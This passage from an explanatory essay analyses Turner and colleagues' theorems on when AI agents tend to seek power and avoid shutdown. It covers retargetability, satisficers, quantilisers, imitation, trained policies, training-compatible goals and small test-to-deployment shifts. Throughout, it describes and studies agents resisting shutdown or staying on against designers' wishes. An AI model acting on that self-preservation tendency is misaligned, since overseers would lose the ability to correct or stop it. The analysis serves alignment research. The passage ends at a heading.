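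Turner gives a general test for when a symmetry between states carries over to their features. Relabelling the states and then reading their features must give the same result as reading the features and then relabelling the features. The one-feature-per-place version of the robot's building passes this test when each off-place is swapped with a library, because the two off-places share a feature and so do the two libraries. The version with amounts fails for this swap, because no relabelling of books and tools turns "no books, no tools" into "one book".

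### Goals about whole histories

A goal can also depend on the whole sequence of events. Turner compared goals about sequences of observations with goals about sequences of observations and actions, and got very different results.

In a short example game, the first move is either fatal or safe. After a safe move, the player presses a red or blue button twice, and each time the screen shows the colour just pressed. After a fatal move, the player still chooses buttons, but they have no effect and the screen stays black. In this example, all the numbers the goal assigns are different.

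| What the goal assigns numbers to | Outcomes after death | Outcomes after survival | Share of arrangements that favour survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The sequence of screens | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The sequence of screens and buttons | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

A longer game widens the differences. With ten button presses after the first move, goals about the final screen still favour survival in 2/3 of the arrangements. Goals about the sequence of screens favour it in 1,024 out of 1,025, because each series of presses after survival produces a different sequence. If goals can also depend on which buttons are pressed, there are 1,024 outcomes for survival and 1,024 for death, so the tendency disappears. Turner describes the tendency as strong for goals about observation histories, moderate for goals about states and nonexistent for goals about histories that include actions.

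Any environment can be given an inert record of every action the agent takes. The record changes nothing else, but each sequence of actions now leads to its own state, and with independent, identically distributed rewards every state has the same POWER. As the critic pointed out, this is awkward for the theory, because it would be strange if such a record could stop intelligent agents from seeking resources.

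Turner replied that the logbook is strange because it continues to record the agent's choices after the agent has been destroyed. A security camera couldn't do that, since a destroyed robot has no further effect on what the camera sees. He also pointed out that the old goals still exist in the new environment as the goals that ignore the log, and among them the tendency to survive is as strong as before. The tendency disappears only when we also count goals such as pressing red, then blue, then blue, whether or not the agent survives.

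The critic answered that a log needn't be a separate object. In a deterministic world whose history can be worked out backwards from its present state, that state already contains a record of the past, unless two different actions have exactly the same effect. A goal that assigns an unrelated number to every exact configuration of atoms could then reward any sequence of actions. The counting argument gives no reason to exclude such goals. Excluding them requires a judgement about which goals people or training processes are likely to produce, and both Turner and the critic expected these to be more structured than a random table of numbers.

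The same difference appears with a chatbot whose state is the text of the conversation so far and which can always add any message it likes. No message limits what it can write later, so for goals about the text, every message leaves equally many options open. The critic argued that a sales bot earning money over a long period in a world like ours might take over computers to secure its payments. Turner agreed that a particular reward function could have this effect, but denied that most reward functions over the text would. If the model also includes ways for people to interfere with the bot, its structure changes and the count has to be redone.

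### Hidden information

All the theorems in Turner and colleagues' paper assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can see which state it is in. They note that most real-world tasks are only partially observable. A warehouse robot, for example, can't see what is behind a closed door.

Turner and Tadepalli remove part of this restriction. Their counting argument applies to any finite list of outcomes the agent might bring about, such as screens, whole trajectories or items received, and doesn't require the agent to see the full state. In the Montezuma's Revenge analysis, the goals are about what appears on the screen. If the environment is random, the agent chooses among probability distributions over these outcomes, which they call outcome lotteries, and the argument works the same way as long as the larger set of lotteries contains copies of the smaller one.

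But hidden information tends to create the kind of irregular lottery that makes copies rare. An agent that opens one of two doors without knowing which room is behind it gets a lottery between the rooms, with odds that depend on the situation. If shutdown is certain and the odds are 63 to 37, the exact condition fails, as it did for the robot that might get stuck in the Hall.

Turner and Tadepalli write that their general theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but that they don't see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. Turner also acknowledges that the results don't deal with an agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. An agent with mistaken beliefs about its environment could avoid shutdown when its goal doesn't require it, or get shut down by accident.

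## Why does the result survive when the agent does not optimise?

Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorems describe agents that always pick a best option. But people settle for something good enough, planning programs examine only some of their options, and trained systems make mistakes. If the tendency to survive came from optimality, we could learn little about these real agents from the theorems.

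Turner and Tadepalli trace the tendency to retargetability, meaning that changing a process's goal redirects what it does. The pairing of goals in the Pac-Man count relied only on the fact that exchanging two numbers turned a choice of the ghost into a choice of a fruit. The argument therefore also applies to a process that chooses badly, provided that changing its goal redirects it in the same way. Turner uses "retargetable" in much the same sense as Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, who compared a robot that moves a vase to a set place with a ball rolling into a valley. Changing a few entries in the robot's memory sends the vase somewhere else, but no comparably small change sends the ball to a different valley.

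### Simple and n-fold retargetability

Let *p*(*X* | θ) be the probability that a decision process brings about an outcome in the set *X* when its targeting parameter is θ. So far θ has been a utility function, but it can be any input whose parts someone can permute. As before, *A* is the smaller set of outcomes (the ghost) and *B* is the larger one (the two fruits). The process is simply retargetable from *A* to *B* if there is a permutation φ such that, for every θ,

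$$p(A\mid\theta) > p(B\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\; p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta) > p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

The same φ has to work for every θ under which the process favours *A*. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this condition is enough for the "most" relation to hold with *n* = 1, meaning that in every orbit at least as many parameters favour *B* as favour *A*. The proof pairs each parameter that favours *A* with a different one that favours *B*, as in the Pac-Man count.

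A process is *n*-fold retargetable if, in each orbit, *n* permutations meet the three conditions of the earlier counting argument (they redirect the choice, their results are allowed parameters, and no two lead to the same result). The theorem is that *n*-fold retargetability implies the "most" relation with factor *n*.

One example has no utility function. A dial with six settings determines where Pac-Man goes. Setting 1 sends him to the ghost, and the other five send him to a fruit. Swapping setting 1 with each of the others gives five permutations, which map the ghost setting to five different fruit settings. This decision rule is therefore fivefold retargetable, and five times as many settings lead to a fruit as to the ghost.

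If two of the exchanges had led to the same setting, the count would have included that setting twice, which was the error in the earlier example with the three-to-three split.

The definition of retargetability includes some processes that can't be redirected. A rule that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random counts as retargetable from ghost to fruit, because it never favours the ghost and so there is nothing to redirect. The theorem holds trivially for this rule, since a fruit has a 2/3 chance under every parameter. A process fails the definition only if it sometimes favours *A* and no suitable permutation redirects it.

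### A proof from two properties

For most processes, nobody can check every parameter individually, so Turner and Tadepalli derive retargetability from two properties that are easier to verify.

1. **The process is label-blind.** Relabelling the outcomes and their utilities together changes nothing, so *p*(φ·*X* | φ·*u*) = *p*(*X* | *u*). If a process picks the ghost 30% of the time, it picks the cherry 30% of the time once ghost and cherry have exchanged utilities.
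2. **A larger set is never less likely than a part of it.** If *B* contains *X*, then *p*(*X* | *u*) ≤ *p*(*B* | *u*). This is true of any probability.

Now let φ be a swap that maps *A* into *B*, and suppose that the process favours *A* under the utility function *u*. Then

$$p(B\mid\phi\cdot u)\;\ge\; p(\phi\cdot A\mid\phi\cdot u)\;=\;p(A\mid u)\;>\;p(B\mid u)\;\ge\;p(\phi\cdot A\mid u)\;=\;p(A\mid\phi\cdot u).$$

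Both "≥" steps hold because φ·*A* is a part of *B*. Both equalities follow from label-blindness, and the one on the right also relies on a swap undoing itself, so that φ turns φ·*A* back into *A*. The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that the process favours *A*. Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that the process favours *B* under φ·*u*.

No step in the chain refers to a best option. The chain also shows that, under φ·*u*, *B* is at least as likely as *A* was under *u*, and *A* is at most as likely as *B* was, so *B*'s margin over *A* is at least as large as *A*'s margin over *B* was under *u*.

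If *B* contains *n* copies of *A*, and each swap leaves the other copies where they are, the chain works for each of the *n* swaps. Two swaps never lead to the same utility function. The proof is the one used in the Pac-Man example for distributions over goals, with an outcome's chance of being chosen replacing its chance of being best. It's enough that φ·*A* is at least as likely under φ·*u* as *A* was under *u*. This condition is weaker than exact label-blindness and allows the process to be biased towards *B*. If the goal is uncertain, averaging *p* over a distribution of goals preserves both properties.

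The result also requires each swap to turn the whole menu of options into itself. For example, an agent that always picks its second-best option, with utilities of 10, 4 and 0, picks the ghost under two of the six arrangements and a fruit under four. If we add a tunnel that leads to the ghost or the cherry with equal probability, the agent picks the tunnel under four arrangements, the ghost under one and a fruit under one. Exchanging ghost and cherry leaves the tunnel unchanged, but exchanging ghost and apple produces a tunnel to the apple or the cherry, which isn't on the menu. Only one valid swap remains, so the guaranteed factor falls from 2 to 1, as does the true ratio in this example.

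### Satisficers, Boltzmann agents and minimisers

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to several standard models of imperfect choice:

- A satisficer picks at random among all options whose expected utility reaches a threshold. The idea of settling for good enough comes from the economist Herbert Simon.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent prefers better options but sometimes picks worse ones. It chooses an option of expected utility *v* with probability proportional to e^(*v*/*T*), where the temperature *T* sets how erratic it is.
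- A utility minimiser picks the worst option.
- A best-of-*k* agent draws *k* options at random, with repeats possible, and takes the best of those.
- A quantiliser draws at random from the top fraction *q* of its options. A base distribution says how much of that fraction each option takes up. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers.

With the utilities 10, 5 and 0, the Boltzmann agent at temperature 1 gives the three outcomes weights of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, e⁵ ≈ 148 and e⁰ = 1. It therefore picks the outcome with utility 10 with probability 22,026/22,175, or 99.3%. The satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks the outcomes with utilities 10 and 5 with probability 50% each.

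Because these rules are label-blind, the ghost's chances depend only on which number it has. Each number belongs to the ghost in two of the six arrangements:

| Rule | Chance of ghost if worth 10 | If worth 5 | If worth 0 | Arrangements favouring ghost / tied / favouring fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 / 0 / 4 |
| Minimiser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 / 0 / 4 |
| Boltzmann, *T* = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 | 2 / 0 / 4 |
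| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 / 4 / 2 |
| Best of two draws | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 2 / 0 / 4 |
| Quantiliser, *q* = 1/2, uniform base | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 / 0 / 4 |

The three probabilities in each row add up to 1, because the agent always ends up with one of the three outcomes and treats the ghost as it would any outcome with the same number. The process favours the ghost only when the ghost's chance is above 1/2, and at most one of the three probabilities can be above 1/2. If one is, the other two are below 1/2, and the four arrangements they cover all favour a fruit. If none is, no arrangement favours the ghost. So the two-to-one relation holds in the Pac-Man case for any label-blind rule.

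The result also holds for an agent that minimises utility, because minimising *u* is the same as maximising −*u*, and the "most" relation holds in every orbit, including that of −*u*. For example, the minimiser survives under (10, 5, 0) and dies under (0, 5, 10), while the maximiser does the opposite.

Turner and Tadepalli print the choice probabilities of the maximiser, minimiser, Boltzmann agent and satisficer for all six arrangements, and their figures agree with the ones above. However, they say in the caption that in each case two thirds of the arrangements give a fruit strictly more probability than the ghost. This is wrong for the satisficer, since their own figures show that two of the six arrangements strictly favour a fruit and four are ties. The theorem still holds for the satisficer because the number of arrangements that strictly favour a fruit (two) is at least twice the number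 that strictly favour the ghost (zero).

The satisficer's threshold changes the count a good deal:

| Threshold | Acceptable outcomes | Favour ghost | Tied | Favour fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or lower | all three | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Above 0, up to 5 | those worth 10 and 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Above 5, up to 10 | the one worth 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Above 10 | none | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the last row, the satisficer has no acceptable option, and Turner and Tadepalli's formula gives both sets a probability of 0. The relation with factor 2 holds in every row, although the rows describe very different agents.

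The Boltzmann agent's temperature has a similar effect. When the ghost is worth 10, the agent favours it at any temperature below about 10.4. At a temperature of 20, the agent chooses the ghost only 42% of the time even when it is worth 10, so all six arrangements favour a fruit. An agent that optimises less strictly can therefore produce a larger majority of arrangements that favour survival.

That doesn't mean it survives more often. If all six arrangements are equally likely, the ghost's average chance is a third of the row total, which is 1/3 for every rule in the first table. More generally, when *B* contains *n* separate copies of *A*, averaging over an orbit makes each copy as likely as *A*, so *B* is on average at least *n* times as likely as *A*. This average takes the margins into account, unlike the count of votes, but it depends on giving every arrangement equal weight.

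### Any rule that looks only at expected utility

For every rule in the first table, the choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general theorem about rules with this feature. If *B* contains *n* copies of *A*, and each swap leaves the menu unchanged, then at least *n* times as many members of each orbit favour *B* as favour *A*.

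The result survives because any rule that depends only on expected utilities is label-blind. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, so relabelling the outcomes in both the lottery and the utility function only changes the order of the terms. For example, if the cherry is worth 10, the apple 5 and the ghost 0, a lottery with a 30% chance of the cherry and a 70% chance of the apple is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5. If we exchange ghost and cherry in both the lottery and the utility function, the new lottery has a 30% chance of the ghost, which is now worth 10. Its expected utility is still 6.5, so a rule that uses only expected utilities treats the two situations the same way.

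The theorem covers even decision rules that seem irrational. An agent might choose the option whose expected utility is closest to 5, or to a random number. It might toss a coin to decide whether to act as a satisficer or a Boltzmann agent. Turner concludes that no clever rule based on expected utility avoids the tendency towards power-seeking, and that combining such rules doesn't help.

Turner takes this to mean that limiting how hard an AI optimises would leave part of the danger in place. A common worry is that an expected-utility agent told to make paperclips would use up the planet to make more of them, and a natural remedy is to ask for only a hundred. Turner thinks most of the courses of action available to a capable AI in the real world would still require it to gain a lot of power first, so an agent that picks any acceptable course will often pick one of those. He now thinks the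 difficulty lies in how easily expected-utility agents can end up aimed at the wrong thing.

The theorem supports the point about easy misdirection only with an added premise about which goals designers are likely to specify by mistake. Its support for the point about satisficers assumes that a satisficer gives every acceptable option the same chance. But a satisficer could, for example, examine its options one at a time and stop at the first acceptable one. If it examines the ghost first, then with a threshold of 3 it goes to the ghost whenever the ghost is worth 10 or 5, which happens in four of the six arrangements. This satisficer isn't label-blind, because its search order is tied to particular outcomes and doesn't change when their utilities do.

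### Decision processes that escape

The simplest process outside the theorem is the stubborn rule that Turner and Tadepalli describe, which picks *A* whatever its parameter is. Every member of every orbit then favours *A*, and no permutation changes the choice. A rule that always picked a fruit would satisfy the definition, as the random rule does, so a fixed choice is a problem only when it is *A*.

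Imitation is a more useful case. An imitator does what its demonstrators did, so if they always let people switch them off, a perfect imitator will too. Changing the utilities of the outcomes has no effect, because the imitator doesn't use them. Turner takes this as a reason to prefer systems that are harder to redirect. He thinks an imitator is far less likely to do something catastrophic, since catastrophic actions usually involve steps that no demonstrator took. However, an imitator can't easily outperform its demonstrators. He also expects this preference to conflict with what people want from advanced AI, because a process that can pursue many different tasks is more useful.

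Whether an imitator escapes the result depends on which input we treat as the targeting parameter. Suppose Pac-Man's demonstrators went to the ghost 90% of the time and to each fruit 5% of the time. If the parameter is the set of demonstrations, relabelling the outcomes gives two other sets, in which the demonstrators mostly went to the cherry or mostly to the apple. The imitator avoids the ghost in two of the three sets, just as a maximiser would. The same mathematics applies to both inputs, but the imitator is reassuring because we know which demonstrations it saw.

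Quantilisers lie between the two extremes. Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for a uniform base, which gives every option the same probability. Designers who want a safe quantiliser would choose a different base, for instance one that describes ordinary human behaviour. Let the base give the ghost 90% and each fruit 5%, with the ghost standing for shutdown or some other modest option:

| Top fraction *q* | Favour ghost | Tied | Favour fruit |
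|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

At *q* = 0.5, the quantiliser picks the cherry only 10% of the time (0.05/0.5), even when the cherry has the highest utility. The other 90% goes to lower-ranked options, mostly or entirely to the ghost. Swapping the utilities doesn't change the outcomes' base probabilities, so the quantiliser isn't label-blind and still favours the ghost after every swap. As *q* shrinks, the quantiliser optimises more strongly and the base probabilities matter less. At *q* = 0.05, it behaves exactly like a maximiser in this example.

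The protection therefore depends on both the base and *q*, and a non-uniform base may give none. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but do not prove, that the tendency holds whenever every option in *B* has at least as much base probability as any option in *A*. In the Pac-Man case, this condition means that each fruit has at least the ghost's base probability. Any fruit better than the ghost would then take at least as large a share of the top fraction, so the ghost can take more than half only if it is the best outcome. Swapping the ghost's utility with either fruit's puts that fruit on top with at least as large a share.

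Turner points out that the result can also be avoided by restricting the agent's goals without changing its decision process. Suppose the agent sees a green pixel whenever it has sought power, and we know that its utility function will be zero whenever the pixel appears. Most permutations of that function then aren't among the goals we expect, so the condition that the permuted functions be allowed parameters fails. He calls the example contrived, and the strategy risky because much of the difficulty of aligning AI is that designers don't know what an objective will lead to.

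### Random outcomes and random actions

The argument may seem to prove too much if it implies that an agent picking outcomes at random tends to survive, because a player who presses random buttons in Pac-Man soon runs into a ghost.

Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing a goal at random to driving to a random destination, and acting at random to turning the steering wheel at random. A driver who picks a random address still stays on the road, because almost every address requires it. In the earlier example from Montezuma's Revenge, only one of the five first moves was safe, and the player could reach 999 screens by surviving and one game-over screen by dying. An agent that picks one of the 1,000 screens at random and then steers towards it survives with probability 99.9%, while an agent that presses a random button survives the first move with probability 20%. An agent pressing random buttons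 would survive ten such moves in a row with probability (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Both figures have the same cause. Many outcomes can be reached only by first getting past a point that few sequences of actions get past. This is also why the same preparatory steps are useful for so many goals. If pressing random buttons got past that point as often as careful play, no step would be especially useful for most goals.

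The results for satisficers and Boltzmann agents are about choices among outcomes, or among lotteries over outcomes. They relax the assumption that the agent selects well, but they keep the assumption that it can bring about whatever it selects. In Turner and Tadepalli's set-up, each lottery appears on the menu once, however many different plans produce it. An agent that chooses among plans faces another menu. Suppose that eight sequences of button presses lead to the ghost, one leads to the cherry and one to the apple:

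| Rule, choosing among the ten plans | Chance of ghost if worth 10 | If worth 5 | If worth 0 | Arrangements favouring ghost / fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 / 4 |
| Boltzmann, *T* = 1 | 0.999 | 0.051 | below 0.001 | 2 / 4 |
| Boltzmann, *T* = 10 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 6 / 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 0 | 4 / 2 |
| Random plan | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6 / 0 |

The number of plans that lead to the ghost doesn't affect the maximiser and hardly affects the Boltzmann agent at a low temperature. For the other agents, the eight plans that lead to the ghost outweigh the larger number of living outcomes, and the tendency reverses. Each rule still depends only on expected utilities, but the menu now has eight plans in *A* and two in *B*, so *B* no longer contains a copy of *A*. How closely the agent optimises therefore determines whether the tendency reverses when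 it chooses among plans, although it made no difference to the two-to-one relation when the agent chose among outcomes.

Turner extends the argument to planners with limited abilities by counting only the options they know how to bring about. The theorem applies to those options if the power-seeking ones contain *n* copies of the others. For example, a maximising Pac-Man who knows only how to reach the ghost and the cherry goes to the ghost under three of the six arrangements. Once he also learns how to reach the apple, he goes to the apple under two arrangements and to the ghost under two.

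## Does the argument apply to policies produced by training?

The decision processes discussed so far take a goal as input and pick an outcome. Reinforcement learning is less direct. Engineers choose a reward function and run a learning algorithm that adjusts a policy to earn more reward. Once training ends, the policy acts on its own, and changing the reward function no longer affects it.

Turner and Tadepalli therefore apply retargetability one stage earlier. Engineers can redirect the training process by changing the reward function, which is the targeting parameter, and the resulting policy may seek power. Training involves chance, for example in a neural network's starting weights, so one reward function can lead to different policies, and each policy can lead to different outcomes. Together, these chances give every outcome a probability for each reward function. The counting theorem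 needs only these probabilities, so it requires no assumption about how the policy works internally.

### Turner's training criterion

Let *f*(*X* | *u*) be the probability that training with the utility function *u* produces a policy that brings about an outcome in the set *X*. It averages over starting weights and any other settings that vary between runs. Suppose that *B* contains *n* copies of *A* through the swaps φ₁, …, φₙ. Turner's criterion is that, for every goal *u* under consideration and every swap,

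$$f(A\mid u)\;\le\; f(\phi_i\cdot A\mid \phi_i\cdot u).$$

The argument requires that if engineers swap the rewards of *A* and one of its copies and train again, the new policies reach the copy at least as often as the old ones reached *A*. The set of goals must also contain every permuted version of its members. Under these conditions, Turner concludes that at least *n* times as many members of each orbit favour *B* as favour *A*. His example of the first condition is a simulated robot that earns reward for moving along one axis. If the engineers reward movement along the other axis instead, training should produce robots that move that way about as reliably.

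The conclusion needs a slightly stronger condition. Turner states the inequality only for *A*, which is enough for *n* = 1, and for any *n* if every policy ends in *A* or *B*. But suppose a trained Pac-Man can also get stuck. Three of the six arrangements might give the ghost 40%, each fruit 10% and getting stuck 40%, while the other three give the ghost 10%, each fruit 40% and getting stuck 10%. If every swap turns an arrangement of one kind into one of the other, the inequality for *A* holds, but three arrangements favour the ghost and three favour the fruits. Requiring the same inequality for each copy of *A* inside *B* restores the factor *n*.

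Researchers can test the criterion by swapping rewards in a simulator and training again. The criterion also requires less symmetry in the environment than the theorems about optimal agents do. If an agent trains only on the first 50 steps of a task, an irregularity at step 51 can't affect what it learns. A random event so rare that it never occurs in training can't affect it either.

Turner works through a learner small enough to check by hand. It has three actions, each with its own outcome, and only one outcome pays a reward of 1. The learner starts with a random action and then mostly repeats the best action it has found. With probability ε it tries one of the other two. After *T* trials, the chance that it settles on a given unrewarded action is (1/3)(1 − ε/2)^(*T*−1). At ε = 0.1 this gives:

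| Trials | Chance of learning the rewarded action | Chance of learning each other action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 58.0% | 21.0% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 0.2% |

Let *A* be one of the outcomes and *B* the other two. After 10 or 100 trials, the learner favours *A* when the reward is on *A* and favours *B* in the other two cases. Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for a bandit learner, which repeatedly tries single actions and learns how much reward each gives. This learner is fourfold retargetable from "down" to the other four possible first moves in Montezuma's Revenge. As in the earlier count of first moves, retargeting redirects the agent between keypresses, not results.

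In these examples every action is equally easy to find. Turner also imagines a trillion actions, of which two lead to one outcome and the rest are split evenly between two other outcomes. In 100 trials, the learner has at most a one-in-five-billion chance of reaching the rare outcome, so putting the reward there almost never redirects the learner. With unlimited trials it would find the reward, and the theorems about optimal agents would apply again. Real training is finite, so whether it can be redirected depends on what the learner finds.

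### Learning algorithms in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli make this point with three learning algorithms of different strength. The reward at the end of each game is a weighted sum of the items the player holds, and the weights for keys, swords, torches and amulets are the targeting parameter. They ask whether permuting these weights can make the trained policy leave the first room.

DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, explores too poorly to leave the room. It never learns from rewards outside the room, so no choice of weights can make it leave. Like the stubborn rule, it stays in the room under every member of every orbit.

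A better algorithm might learn to explore three further rooms. A player who stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key, while one who explores can also finish with a sword, or with both. Turner and Tadepalli consider only positive weights that all differ. They argue that if the trained policy stays for the key, the key must have a larger weight than the sword, so swapping the two weights makes the policy fetch the sword. The algorithm is therefore simply retargetable away from the first room.

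Their list of possible inventories suggests the stronger conclusion that a learner that reliably found the best inventory would leave under every weighting, because with positive weights a sword and a key together are always worth more than a key alone. The swap matters only for a learner that tends to pick up one item or the other.

Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores far more of the game, to be more retargetable still, because it can discover and return to more final inventories. They support these comparisons with argument rather than new training runs. They speculate that better learning algorithms are in general more retargetable, since an algorithm is useful largely because it can train agents for many different tasks. If that is right, power-seeking should appear as training improves. They attribute the harmlessness of the reinforcement learning agents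 of 2022 to incompetence, since those agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes.

Turner gives Minecraft as an illustration, though the theorems don't strictly cover it. If each part of the map had its own reward, a weak learner would stay near its starting point whatever the rewards were. A strong one would usually have to travel far, so it would learn to tame a horse or to use the Nether, a region where each step covers eight times the distance. It is plausible that algorithms become more retargetable as they get better at exploring, but the proofs don't require retargetability to rise with general quality. An algorithm could also improve by imitating good demonstrators more closely, and the utility function would still have no effect on its behaviour.

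### Goals that fit the training data

Trained agents also face situations that did not occur in training. Krakovna and Kramár ask what an agent will do in them if all we know is how it behaved in training. They assume that the agent has learned a goal, which they represent as a reward function. This function may differ from the one its trainers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

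They illustrate the idea with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour in training fits both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the trained agent ran past it to the end.

In the theorem, the agent arrives in a new state where one action leads to shutdown for certain. The model has these features:

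- No state from training is reachable from the new one.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The shutdown state pays its reward once, while the agent can return to some other states again and again.
- The agent cares enough about the future that, for at least one such recurrent state, the expected discounted number of visits *V* is greater than 1.

Here *V* is the expected sum of γ^(*t*−1) over the steps *t* at which the agent is in the recurrent state, starting from the step after the new one. Suppose shutdown is strictly best under some compatible goal, which gives shutdown the reward *r*_off and the recurrent state the reward *r*_s. Shutdown returns γ*r*_off, and visiting the recurrent state returns at least γ*Vr*_s, so *r*_off must be larger than *r*_s. If the two rewards are exchanged, visiting the recurrent state returns at least γ*Vr*_off, which is more than the γ*r*_s that shutdown returns,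 so the agent stays on.

Krakovna and Kramár reason that the swapped goal is also training-compatible because neither state appeared in training. Each of the *n* suitable recurrent states receives the large reward in a different swap, so no two swaps give the same goal. The counting theorem implies that shutdown is strictly best for at most one goal in *n* + 1 within each orbit, or at most 20% of the goals when there are four such states. A discount rate closer to 1 makes more recurrent states suitable.

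The rule that shutdown gives its reward only once makes shutdown much less likely to be optimal. Suppose the five-state robot has γ = 0.9 and each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If Off gives its reward at every step, as in the earlier calculations, going to Off is best with probability 35%. If Off gives its reward once, that reward has to exceed the Corridor's reward plus nine times the better room's reward, which happens with probability 1/972 (about 0.1%). Most of the difference comes from how long each state gives reward, and very little from the number of rooms.

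The sign of the rewards matters too. Jarryd Martin and colleagues earlier described an optimal agent that heads straight for shutdown because every other state has a negative reward.

The step that keeps swapped goals inside the training-compatible set also has a gap. Suppose that in training the robot stayed in a Hall that gave a reward of 1 per step, although it could have opened a door to the new state. Behind the door, shutdown gives a reward of 5 once and a library gives nothing. At γ = 0.9, staying in the Hall is worth 9 from the next step on and opening the door is worth at most 4.05, so this goal fits the robot's behaviour. After the swap, the library gives 5 per step and opening the door is worth 40.5. A robot with that goal would have opened the door in training, so the swapped goal isn't training-compatible. The case for applying the theorem is therefore strongest when someone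 moves the agent into a new setting that it couldn't have entered during training.

Krakovna and Kramár say their result shows that power-seeking incentives are "probable" and "predictive", terms they take from Rohin Shah. An incentive is probable if it is likely to arise in trained agents, and predictive if it lets us foresee undesirable behaviour in new situations. The first claim is only as good as their assumption that training draws a goal uniformly from the compatible set. The second covers only the choice between shutting down and doing anything else.

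Predictions about power in general are harder to make. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power, in which case the convergence thesis predicts nothing about its choice. According to the paper, predictions should be better for agents with a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) criticises Krakovna and Kramár for moving the idealisation from optimality to training-compatibility without removing it. The criticism is fair, and if anything too mild, because the agent in their proof still acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned.

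### Small changes between testing and deployment

Krakovna and Kramár consider a new situation that has nothing in common with training. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, consider deployment conditions that differ only slightly from the test conditions. They call an agent safe if it ends up in a set of states that it can't leave, such as being shut down, and ask whether a small change in conditions can make a safe agent unsafe.

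Their theorem about near-optimal policies requires a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of the optimal value in the test environment reaches shutdown in at most *N* steps on average. If the new environment is similar enough, and its shutdown states are clearly separated from all other states, then every policy within ε/2 of optimal there reaches shutdown in at most *N* + 1 steps on average.

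They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, under which two states are close if each action pays about the same in both and leads to states that are themselves close:

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\{c_R\,|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)| + c_T\,W_d(P(s_1,a),P(s_2,a))\}.$$

*W*_d is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. The constants *c*_R and *c*_T add up to 1. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close match in the other.

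The theorem fails if some ordinary state closely resembles shutdown. Gunter and colleagues construct a "playing dead" state that gives almost no reward. An agent there stays put at almost every step but can escape with a small probability δ per step. At δ = 0.001, it would take 1,000 steps on average to escape. The altered environment can be arbitrarily close to the original, yet every route that used to lead to real shutdown now leads to the imitation, so no policy, near-optimal or otherwise, can reach real shutdown. The example therefore concerns a faulty off switch more directly than a deceitful agent.

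Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of safety is weak. An agent could resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe. An environment with a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown at every step would also count as safe, with *N* equal to a million. The theorem may cover only changes that are too small to be useful, and the metric takes a lot of computation in large environments. The theorem also does not help if nobody knows what goal the agent has learned.

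### Does reward become the goal?

The last two sections model a trained agent as pursuing some reward function. Turner criticised a version of that idea in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He was discussing model-free policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of the actions that came before a high reward and do not build an explicit model of the environment. In Turner's view, rewarding a robot for putting away rubbish strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as those for recognising rubbish and moving towards it. He predicted that deep reinforcement learning agents would not come to value the reward signal itself above all. He also denied that reward functions are best understood as utility functions, which in this example would mean treating the reward as a measure of how good a tidy room is.

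If he is right, we can infer little about trained policies from a theorem about the optimal policies of most reward functions. For example, a robot with a set of tidying habits may have no preference about whether it is switched off.

The retargetability theorem can still apply in principle despite this objection, because it depends only on whether swapping rewards swaps outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli accept the point about reward in a footnote. They speculate that different reward functions would still train different internal goals into a capable agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities.

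But the objection is stronger in practice. Under the methods Turner describes, the reward of a state that training never visits affects no update, so swapping the rewards of two unvisited states, such as shutdown and a distant library, does not change the trained policy. If that policy lets people switch it off, it will still do so after every such swap. Krakovna and Kramár avoid this problem only because their swaps change the goal that the agent might have learned, not the reward that the trainers give. No engineer makes these swaps. The swapped goals are possibilities that the training data leave open, and the result depends on how likely training is to produce each one.

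Others think Turner's claim is too broad. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. One commenter held that Turner's argument applies only to a narrow, largely obsolete class of agents that excludes humans and language models. Another suggested that the two sides mean different things, since training searches for policies that earn high reward, but the resulting policy need not have reward as its goal.

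That distinction helps here because the counting theorem needs only the claim about training. Turner later restated his claim as one about motivations that concern the reward signal itself. He added that identifying an AI's primary motivations takes more careful tests than reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

### How Turner's assessment changed

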